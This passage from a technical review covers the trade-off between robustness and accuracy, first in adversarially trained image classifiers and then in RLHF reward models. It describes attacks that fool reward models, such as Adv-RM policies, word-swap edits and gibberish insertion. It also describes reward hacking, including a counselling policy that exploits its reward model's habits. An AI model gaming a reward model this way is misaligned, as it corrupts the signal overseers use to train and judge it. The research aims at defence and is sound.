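$$\lambda_1 \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac14(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2).$$

It rises whenever $\lambda_2$ is more than three times $\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, it increases from 1 to 2.75, even though the true model fits every example.

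The harm comes from a mismatch between the learner's bias toward short vectors and the directions in which ordinary inputs vary most. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the harm cannot occur if inputs vary equally in all directions, or if there are enough examples to determine every coefficient. They illustrate the effect with a curve fitted to a staircase. The smoothest curve through a few points is a straight line that stays close to the stairs throughout. Adding correct points just beside the original ones forces the curve to follow individual steps, and it then swings far from the stairs where data are sparse.

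On this account, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as training sets grow, as it does on subsets of CIFAR-10. Raghunathan and colleagues also cite concurrent theoretical work by Min and others. In that work, more data first widens the gap and then closes it if the attacker is weak, but the gap persists even with unlimited data if the attacker can change the true answer.

### Unlabelled and generated pictures

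Unlabelled pictures can supply some of the missing information. In robust self-training, a developer trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures and uses it to label a large unlabelled collection. The developer then trains a new network adversarially on both sets. The ordinary classifier's labels keep the robust network close to it on typical pictures, where the staircase curve was inaccurate. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the robust model has no more clean error than the ordinary one, and its robust error equals its clean error.

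They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra pictures, a WideResNet-28-10 and a 20-step attack at 8/255. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Training | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary, with self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial, with self-training | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
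| Consistency under attack only | 500,000 | 83.2 | 56.5 |

Self-training raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy by 4.5 points and its robust accuracy by 12.7. The ordinary network also gained from the extra pictures, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two narrowed only from 7.9 points to 4.6. The last row shows that the labels matter. The method in that row used the extra pictures only to make the network's answers stable under attack, and its clean accuracy was lower than with no extra pictures.

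Later work replaced collected images with generated ones. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 300 million generated images and no real ones, and it reached 93.3% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The generators had learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so those images evidently contain more useful information than adversarial training extracts from them directly.

### TRADES: choosing a balance

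Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the balance between the two accuracies into an explicit setting. Their method, TRADES, starts by splitting robust error in two. A classifier fails on an input under attack if it gives the wrong label for the input itself or for some allowed alteration of it. So every failure is one of the following:

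- a natural error, where the classifier mislabels the unaltered input
- a boundary error, where it labels the unaltered input correctly but an allowed alteration changes the answer

No input can be both, so the rates add up:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. Its robust error of 54.2% consists of 12.7% natural error and 41.5% boundary error.

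Training cannot minimise these rates directly, because an error count has no useful gradient. TRADES replaces each with a smooth loss and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that a sum of this kind gives an upper bound on how far robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error, and that no tighter bound of this form holds for every distribution. Ordinary adversarial training compares the output on the altered picture with the label. TRADES compares it with the output on the original picture, so the label affects only the term for clean accuracy. The comparison is at its minimum when nothing has changed, and the gradient there is zero, so the search for the worst alteration has to begin from a small random shift.

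The weight $1/\lambda$ determines how much the developer will pay for stability. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255) and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step attack:

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 91.3 | 89.6 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 85.2 | 81.7 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 26.5 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.2 | 50.6 |

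As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a steadily larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 increases robust accuracy by 11.2 points and reduces clean accuracy by 1.8, while raising it from 2 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 2.4 points and reduces clean accuracy by 3.5. On MNIST, the same range of weights reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

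Changing the weight only moves a network along this curve, but TRADES also improved the curve slightly. With a larger network and a weight of 1, it reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for standard adversarial training under the same kind of attack. However, Hou and Liu cite a 2020 study in which plain adversarial training offered comparable trade-offs when developers changed the training radius. Extra data improved the curve much more. Raghunathan and colleagues used the 500,000 unlabelled pictures to raise a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 84.0% to 89.7% and its robust accuracy from 55.4% to 63.1%.

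### How far scale can go

If data help this much, one can ask what unlimited data and computation would achieve. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures, in more than 200 runs, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

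Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. $F$ is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures the statistical difference between generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. A second fit estimates robust accuracy from the loss $L$ as approximately $1.26 - 0.75L$.

Because the exponents are small, halving the term for network size takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the term for data takes about 20 times as many pictures. The last term does not shrink with scale. For their best model, with 366 million parameters, 500 million training samples and a distance of about 1.7, the formula gives a loss of 0.70, of which the fixed term is 0.56. A larger network and more pictures of the same quality could therefore remove only about a fifth of the loss, and robust accuracy would level off at about 83%.

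With perfect generated pictures ($F = 0$), the fixed term is 0.48 and the ceiling is about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that ceiling would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. The exact ceiling is uncertain, because a more complicated formula they fitted has a fixed term of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87%, and both figures extrapolate from networks that scored below 75%.

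The formulas were more immediately useful for planning. They implied that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%.

Some of the predicted ceiling seems to come from attacked pictures that no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their group label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong, and then the originals. GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, labelled the attacked versions too. The people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals. The researchers counted a picture as valid if two of the four labellers identified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.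 By this rule 727 pictures were invalid, and in 39% of these most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the ceiling from the first formula. The agreement is suggestive, but three colleagues are a very small sample, and nobody checked that assumption. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The higher figure probably overstates its robustness, because only the pictures it had failed on were checked for validity. The attacks also targeted the network, not the people.

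The fitted laws describe one family of networks, and a different design has since done better with less data. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer beat the best WideResNet by 1.3 points in robust accuracy and 2.1 in clean accuracy. Better design can therefore raise both, although neither network is near the projected ceiling for robustness.

### Combining a robust and an ordinary classifier

A method reduces the trade-off if it improves a single classifier's accuracy on either ordinary or adversarial inputs without lowering its accuracy on the other, against the same attacker. Many methods mainly make it easier to choose a balance between the two.

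One option is to run a robust and an ordinary network together and average their class probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}.$$

An attacker can usually make the ordinary network completely confident in a wrong class. The weighted average of the two networks' probabilities still gives the right answer if the robust network, which has weight $\alpha$, rates the right class above every other class by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ that margin is 0.67, so the average is still right when the robust network gives 90% to the right class and 5% to the wrong one. On an unaltered picture, if the robust network gives 50% to the wrong class and 30% to the right one, the average is right as long as the ordinary network is confident in the right class.

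The combination works well only if the robust network has high confidence when it is right, even under attack, and low confidence when it is wrong. *MixedNUTS* (2024) strengthens this pattern by applying a nonlinear transformation to the robust network's raw class scores before averaging. A grid search sets the transformation's three parameters together with α, so neither network needs further training. The transformation hardly changes the robust network's own accuracy.

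The mixture reached 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 83.1% and 41.8% on CIFAR-100, and 81.5% and 58.5% on ImageNet. An earlier mixture, which used an additional trained network to set the balance, had almost the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 68.1% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the earlier mixture was 2.1 points better on clean images and 3.1 points worse under attack.

Mixing improves the available trade-offs because the ordinary network adds information that the robust one lacks, but a trade-off remains. The mixture was somewhat less robust than the best single network on RobustBench at the time, which had a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10, and its clean accuracy was still more than four points below that of the best ordinary classifier. It also needs about 500 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues' single transformer later surpassed it in both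 robustness and clean accuracy.

### Telling the network how strong an attack to expect

Instead of training a separate network for each radius, Hou and Liu give a single network the expected radius as an extra input. They convert the radius into a set of sine and cosine values, and a small additional network turns these into a scale $\Gamma(\varepsilon)$ and a shift $B(\varepsilon)$ for each internal channel. If $F(x)$ is the signal at some layer, the adjusted signal is

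$$(1 + \Gamma(\varepsilon)) \odot F(x) + B(\varepsilon),$$

where ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. During training they draw the radius at random from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 (over 255), choosing 0 more often than the others, and attack at that radius. At higher settings the network learns to scale its internal signals down. The addition increases a ResNet-18's parameters by 4.6% and its computation by less than 0.1%.

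On CIFAR-10, the network had 93.9% clean accuracy when told to expect no attack, and 45.2% robust accuracy when told to expect one of 8/255. The separately trained specialists had 95.1% and 43.1%. But the pair of figures 93.9% and 45.2% does not describe any one classifier, because it requires someone to change the setting according to whether an attack is under way. With a fixed setting the results are as follows, using a 20-step attack:

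| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional network, set to 0 | 93.9 | 11.7 |
| Conditional network, set to 8/255 | 87.4 | 45.2 |
| Standard adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.1 | 43.1 |
| Adversarial training at random radii, no setting | 87.6 | 39.2 |

The setting therefore lets the user choose a balance between clean accuracy and robustness, much like the weight in TRADES, except that the user can change it after training. The second and third rows do show a smaller real gain, of 3.4 points on clean pictures and 2.1 points under attack. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network has to be told the threat level, and they leave detecting it to future work. An attacker would also have a strong reason to fool such a detector.

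The results are also weaker on harder data. On Tiny-ImageNet with a larger network, the conditional model had 21.8% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialist. In a test on news articles, where the attack replaced words with synonyms, the conditional model kept 94.1% clean accuracy. Its accuracy against the strongest attack was 19.8%, compared with 23.3% for a model trained for that attack.

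### Asking less of difficult examples

Some training images lie so close to the boundary between classes that a tiny change alters the network's answer. Researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial training should give these images more weight or less. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the importance of such images on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Alignment*. They selected correctly classified images that an attack of radius 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual radius, could make the network misclassify.

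Weakening or omitting the training attacks on the boundary pictures had almost no effect on the network's final robustness, and a suitably small attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other pictures greatly reduced robustness. Full-strength attacks on the boundary pictures therefore seem to lower clean accuracy without improving robustness.

Wang and colleagues' training method uses weaker attacks on these pictures and adds a consistency term. For this term, the method makes two varied copies of each picture, for example with different crops, attacks both and blends them. The term trains the network so that its output on the blended picture matches a blend of its outputs on the two unattacked copies. This is meant to let the network's internal response change gradually with the picture, as long as the final label stays the same.

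For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the new method raised clean accuracy from 82.9% with standard adversarial training to 83.7%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 2.0 and 0.6 points. Because both accuracies improved at the same radius, the trade-off did shrink, but the gains are small compared with the roughly eleven points of clean accuracy that a ResNet-18 loses to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Much of the gain may also come from consistency training rather than from this particular method. An older consistency method reached 83.4% and 47.7% on CIFAR-10 in the same tests, and its differences from the new method are about as large as the variation between runs.

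Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reach a related conclusion from the images that a network most often gets wrong during training. In a simple logistic model, an example's pull on the weights depends on its distance from the boundary. An attack of size 0.4 raises the pull from 0.38 to 0.48 for an example at a distance of 0.5, but only from 0.007 to 0.010 for one at a distance of 5. Attacks therefore make hard examples much harder but barely change easy ones.

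Lee and colleagues followed the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training pictures through adversarial training. When the network began to fit the hard pictures late in training, its robust accuracy on test pictures started to fall quickly. Its accuracy on the easy training pictures did not change. They conclude that the network was memorising the hard pictures instead of learning anything general from them. Dropping the hard pictures late in training improved test accuracy for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but more for the adversarially trained ones.

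Deciding how many pictures to drop is difficult, so Lee and colleagues keep them all and soften their labels. A hard picture of a cat might have a target of 80% cat, with the rest spread over other classes, while an easy one stays close to 100%. Training then pushes the network less strongly to memorise the hard picture. Their main goal is robust accuracy, but clean accuracy may benefit too, since fitting atypical pictures during adversarial training can lower it. If so, the large data requirement of robust training depends partly on which examples the network has to fit and how closely.

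## What robust training costs a reward model

Training a reward model involves the same choice between useful features and robust ones. In ordinary answers, length and formatting often correlate with quality, because people who know more about a question tend to write more and a well-organised answer may use headings or lists. But a policy can produce a long, neatly formatted answer that is wrong. Length and formatting are therefore the text counterparts of non-robust features in photographs, and a reward model that ignores them loses some information about the quality of ordinary answers.

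Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how well features such as lists and technical jargon predict which answer is preferred. They used 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which developers have trained many leading open reward models. When only one answer used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon the figure was 54.4%. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that people and GPT-4 both favour longer answers, bold text, lists and exclamation marks.

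Such figures cannot show whether readers like lists or whether better answers happen to contain them. To separate the two, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrite the result without the exaggeration, so that both versions came from the same model. People compared 100 such pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, the exaggerated feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

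Reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of these pairs. For reward models, disagreement exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness but was only about 15% on lists, which people also liked. A reward model that ignored lists would therefore fail to reward something its users want.

### The value of length

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) tests what happens when a reward model stops using answer length. The longer answer is the preferred one in 58% of the paper's test pairs, so a rule that always picks the longer answer would be right 58% of the time.

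They first trained an ordinary reward model, then a small network to predict the reward model's score from the answer's length alone. The predicted score rose steeply with length for short answers, levelled off for longer ones and sometimes fell slightly for very long ones. They then trained the reward model further with the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its score and the small network's prediction. They alternated between the two networks, training each for eight steps at a time, so that the prediction tracked the reward model as it changed.

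The new reward model was less accurate on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer and more accurate on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell slightly. The first group is larger, so a fall like this is likely. If accuracy dropped by five points on the first group and rose by five on the second, overall accuracy would fall by 0.8 points.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the model has stopped using length as a shortcut and can judge quality as well as before. That is right if the people who labelled the pairs preferred long answers regardless of quality, because some of their labels are then wrong. If the longer answers were better, the model has lost useful information, just as an image classifier does when it drops a non-robust feature. The labelled pairs alone are not enough to tell which is true.

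Length bias is easier to remove where length carries no information about quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics questions, whose answers can be made longer or shorter without changing whether they are correct. An older reward model scored longer answers higher, while some current ones overcorrect and score them lower. Deleting the direction that encodes length in the model's internal signals closed the gap in both cases without lowering baseline accuracy.

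Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a milder correction for all five of their features, adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version was the rejected answer. The model kept its overall score on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, but its average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### Training on answers that fool the model

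These corrections need someone to name the feature first. Bukharin and colleagues instead train a policy to find whatever fools the reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$ that stands in for true quality. The attacking policy receives the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x), \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

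The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting model's answers to prompt $x$. The constant $C$ is large enough that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. The weight λ is between 8 and 12, so above the threshold, the policy gains most by making $R_2$ as low as possible. With scores scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ at 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target gets a reward of 21 if it scores −2 on the second model, but −9 if it scores 1 there.

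The unequal weighting of the two models and the threshold both matter in this reward. In a synthetic test, the full method fooled the target on 92.9% of training prompts. Weighting the models equally reduced this to 16.4%, and removing the threshold reduced it to zero.

In attacks on three leading reward models, human judges confirmed 100% of those on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% of those on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B and 79% of those on Nemotron-4-340B. Swapping words for synonyms succeeded in 13% to 20% of cases. The models had different weaknesses. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation.

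To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer that the model scored above average, and labeled the attack as the rejected answer. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. The process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

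The repaired model was at least as accurate as before on RewardBench overall. The figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.3 | 97.2 | 61.2 | 85.4 | 89.4 |
| Adv-RM | 84.0 | 96.1 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 90.7 |

The drop on Chat is four of that category's 358 pairs. Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each reward model to keep. Using the same benchmark to select and evaluate the models makes both rows look better than they would on new pairs, and it could hide a small loss.

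The gain in policy training was clearer. Policies trained with Adv-RM kept improving over their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. The best policy was only slightly better, so most of the benefit came from delaying the decline. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples are too similar and that the reward model overfits to them.

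Unlike removing length, this repair barely reduced accuracy on ordinary answers. A probable reason is that length helps predict which of two ordinary answers people prefer, while gibberish in the middle of an answer does not, so a reward model can learn to mark gibberish down without losing accuracy. These weaknesses resemble Nakkiran's network-specific bugs in image classifiers. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other, which fits this explanation.

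The procedure risks mislabeling good answers because nobody checks the new labels. It treats an answer as a rejected example when the two reward models disagree about it strongly enough, and they might disagree that strongly about an unusual but excellent answer. The attack also misses any bad answer that both models score highly.

### Training against small edits

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, provide the most detailed comparison of training methods. They tested a three-billion-parameter reward model on 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones. The attacker edits a bad answer until it scores higher than the good one or the attack reaches 512 steps. At each step it tries 256 edited versions and keeps the best 16.

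They tested three kinds of edit:

- random edits, which insert, delete or swap letters and words
- gradient-guided swaps, which use the reward model's own gradient to choose replacement words
- fluent word swaps, in which a second language model proposes words that fit the context

In a fourth attack they inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer. Here the attack succeeds if the score goes up at all.

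Most of the training methods match the attacks. Training against edits and inserted sentences makes one change to an answer at each step and penalises the reward model if the score rises. PGD training shifts the vectors that represent the words in the direction that most raises the loss. Paraphrase training penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. The combined method uses all of these except paraphrase training.

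The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets (a failed attack counts as 512 steps). Ordinary loss is the loss on unaltered held-out pairs. Ordinary accuracy is the average accuracy on two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and a set of human preferences.

| Training | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent word swaps | Inserted sentence | Ordinary loss | Ordinary accuracy |
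|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 | 0.184 | 63.3 |
| Random edits | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71) | 1.79 | 0.174 | 63.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 | 0.176 | 63.2 |
| PGD | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (66) | 1.99 | 0.174 | 63.3 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 | 0.173 | 63.4 |
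| Paraphrases | 92.7 (128) | 94.0 (118) | 98.7 (61) | 2.23 | 0.171 | 62.7 |
| Combined | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 | 0.177 | 62.9 |

The combined method nearly tripled the number of edits needed for two of the attacks, and ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, which may be noise. When Tamber and colleagues increased the strength of random-edit training in three stages, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 63.0% to 63.6%, whereas a trade-off would lower it. Every method in the table also lowered the loss on ordinary pairs.

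Stronger training protected the model more against some attacks. At the highest strength tested, training on gradient-guided swaps reduced the success rate of random edits to 30.3% and of gradient-guided swaps to 42.0%, but fluent word swaps still succeeded 89.7% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 62.8%.

Tamber and colleagues then used larger reward models, with eight billion parameters, to train policies. At its highest strength, the combined method gave slightly higher loss on ordinary pairs than no adversarial training (0.158 against 0.157), but also slightly higher benchmark accuracy (67.1% against 66.9%). A language-model judge still preferred the policies trained with the robust reward model. With the weaker of two KL penalties, it preferred the policy from the robust model in 46.5% of comparisons and the policy from the ordinary one in 42.5%; with the stronger penalty, it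 did so in 45.8% and 38.9%. The policies from robust reward models also stayed closer to their starting point. Loss on ordinary pairs is evidently a poor guide to which reward model will train the better policy.

### Paraphrases

Paraphrase training was the weakest method in that comparison, but applying it more strongly has a larger effect and visibly lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed the prompts and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some changes were paraphrases or typing errors, and others added quotation marks or useless comments to computer code. Leading reward models were less accurate after most of these changes, sometimes falling below chance.

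In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the correct solution has its result in a box and the incorrect one has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. A reward model can therefore score well on RewardBench partly by relying on formatting, a non-robust feature, and a model that learns to ignore formatting will lose those points even though it judges mathematics no worse.

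To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues trained it on answers $y$ with human scores $s$ and machine-written paraphrases $\tilde{y}$, minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2\big].$$

The first term trains the model to match the human score, and the second trains it to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. Here α is 10, which gives the second term a large weight. The table compares this model with one trained on the first term alone.

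| RewardBench category | Original pairs, ordinary training (%) | Original pairs, paraphrase training (%) | Altered pairs, ordinary training (%) | Altered pairs, paraphrase training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Accuracy on the original pairs fell in every category, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose by 3 to 4 points in three categories, including on changes that have little to do with paraphrasing. Adversarial training likewise makes image classifiers more robust but less accurate on ordinary inputs.

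Wu and colleagues consider accuracy on the altered pairs the better measure of quality because quirks of the benchmark inflate it less. By that measure, the robust model is better in every category except Safety, where it lost accuracy on both the original and the altered pairs. Quirks of the benchmark cannot easily explain that loss. The training data contained no examples specifically about safety, which Wu and colleagues think is why the robustness did not extend to it.

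Much of the loss came from the paraphrases rather than the penalty. When Wu and colleagues added the paraphrases as extra training answers with the original scores, accuracy fell by 4.8 points on Safety and 3.1 on Chat Hard. A machine-written paraphrase sometimes changes what an answer means, and giving it the original score teaches the reward model to ignore that change in meaning.

The robust model was still more useful for choosing answers. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, and a language-model judge preferred the robust model's picks more often than the ordinary model's. The judge also more often preferred answers from policies trained on the robust model's picks. The robust model's highest win rate across these tests was 59%.

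### Rewriting answers to change their quality

Training on paraphrases teaches a reward model to ignore differences in wording. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also teaches it which differences affect an answer's quality. For each question, a language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, and the better of the two versions becomes the preferred answer in a new training pair.

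A second set of training pairs discourages reliance on style. Srivastava and colleagues take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so whatever differences remain in length or polish should not affect the score, and the pair is labelled a tie. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the loss for such a pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

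which is smallest when the scores are equal. This avoids the main weakness of paraphrasing, since nobody has to rewrite an answer without altering its substance.

This training raised average RewardBench accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5% for a Bradley–Terry reward model built on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1% on Safety, from 58.9% to 65.8% on Chat Hard and from 91.2% to 95.7% on Reasoning. The model also did better than an ordinary one on pairs altered as in reWordBench. In best-of-32 selection, a judge preferred its choice 44.8% of the time and the ordinary model's 21.9% of the time, and the rest were ties.

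These gains do not show that robustness itself raises accuracy, because the new pairs were generated by a more capable model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and contain information about quality that the original data lacked. An ordinary reward model given the same amount of new information might also have improved. When Srivastava and colleagues used an open model, Gemma 3 27B, to generate the pairs instead, average accuracy still rose, from 80.6% to 85.2%, but Gemma 3 27B is also larger than the reward model trained on them.

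Chat was the exception, with accuracy falling by 0.3 to 1.5 points in all six combinations of base model and training loss that Srivastava and colleagues tested. It also fell slightly with Adv-RM and with paraphrase training. Chat is the easiest category for most of these models, and surface features may be a good guide to the better answer on easy pairs. If so, these falls are the text equivalent of the loss in clean accuracy seen in image classifiers, and improvements in other categories hide them in the average.

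### Is robustness free?

Tamber and colleagues conclude that models can gain robustness without losing effectiveness. Their results support this only for the limited robustness they achieved. After combined training, fluent word swaps still succeeded in 291 of 300 attacks (97%), though the attacker needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. Hou and Liu's runs at different radii showed that in image classifiers, too, a little robustness lowers accuracy much less than a lot does.

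Tamber and colleagues also chose their training strengths in a way that made them less likely to find a drop in ordinary accuracy. Their medium strength was the one with the lowest loss on ordinary pairs, and they aimed to pick a high strength that still had a lower loss on those pairs than no adversarial training. The study therefore shows that some useful robustness is available within that limit, but it provides little evidence about what happens beyond it. Wu and colleagues weighted robustness heavily without such a limit, and their model lost several points.

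The 97% figure is also hard to interpret, because some of the successful attacks may have improved the answer. The attacker can change any number of words within 512 steps, and nobody checks that the edited answer is still worse than the good one. One published attack started from a set of harmful instructions. After 195 swaps, the text still contained most of the instructions but ended with a statement that the request was illegal. The reward model was wrong to prefer this text, but the edits had given it a reason for a higher score.

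A weaker attack would have made the defences look much better than they are. Tamber and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that ranks search results. When the attack was limited to 128 search steps, training on random edits appeared to reduce its success rate from 72% to 9%, but under the full search the rate fell only from nearly 100% to 78%. Weak attacks also caused the inflated results that AutoAttack exposed in image classifiers.

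The lower loss on ordinary inputs in these experiments may come from data augmentation, as with image classifiers trained on few pictures. Preference data are scarce compared with the variety of answers a reward model has to score, so altered copies of the training examples can add useful information. If augmentation is the reason, the benefit should shrink as preference data grow, but none of these studies tested this.

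More data alone can make a reward model more robust, but not reliably. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose developers used 26 million preference pairs and, as far as is known, no adversarial training. Random edits succeeded 57% of the time against the three-billion-parameter version, making it slightly more robust than the model of that size trained with the combined method. The edits succeeded 86% of the time against the one-billion-parameter version and 84% against the eight-billion-parameter version.

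Benchmark accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a reward model ranks answers in the high-reward tail, and it does not show how many weaknesses remain. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to act as a counsellor, using a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. Without correction, the policy came to start about 60% of its replies with "Okay", and its score on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell.

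Another language model had read the policy's replies during training and listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to favour. Baldo and colleagues used the list to build about 15,000 new pairs. In each pair, the preferred answer was a high-scoring reply with none of these habits, and the rejected answer had at least one. They added the pairs to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. But when they trained a new policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell. The policy still exploited the reward model easily, mostly through different habits.

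## Small edits, ties and real differences in quality

A reward model trained to keep its score steady when the wording changes a little may also keep it steady when a small change affects quality. For example, one wrong sign can invalidate a mathematical proof.

### A limit on the change per edit

Suppose an evaluator's score $r$ changes by at most $L$ whenever someone inserts, deletes or replaces one word. Take two answers $y$ and $y'$ that are $k$ such edits apart. A chain of answers $y = y_0, y_1, \dots, y_k = y'$ leads from one to the other, each one edit from the next, so

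$$|r(y) - r(y')| \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} |r(y_i) - r(y_{i-1})| \;\le\; Lk.$$

An attacker who makes ten edits can therefore raise the score by at most $10L$. But a correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign are only one edit apart ($k = 1$), so the same bound limits the difference between their scores to at most $L$.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two aims conflict badly. To keep the gain from ten edits within one point, $L$ can be at most 0.1, and a difference of 0.1 gives the correct proof only a 52.5% chance of winning against the flawed copy. A 95% chance requires a difference of about 3, which would let ten edits gain up to about 30 points.

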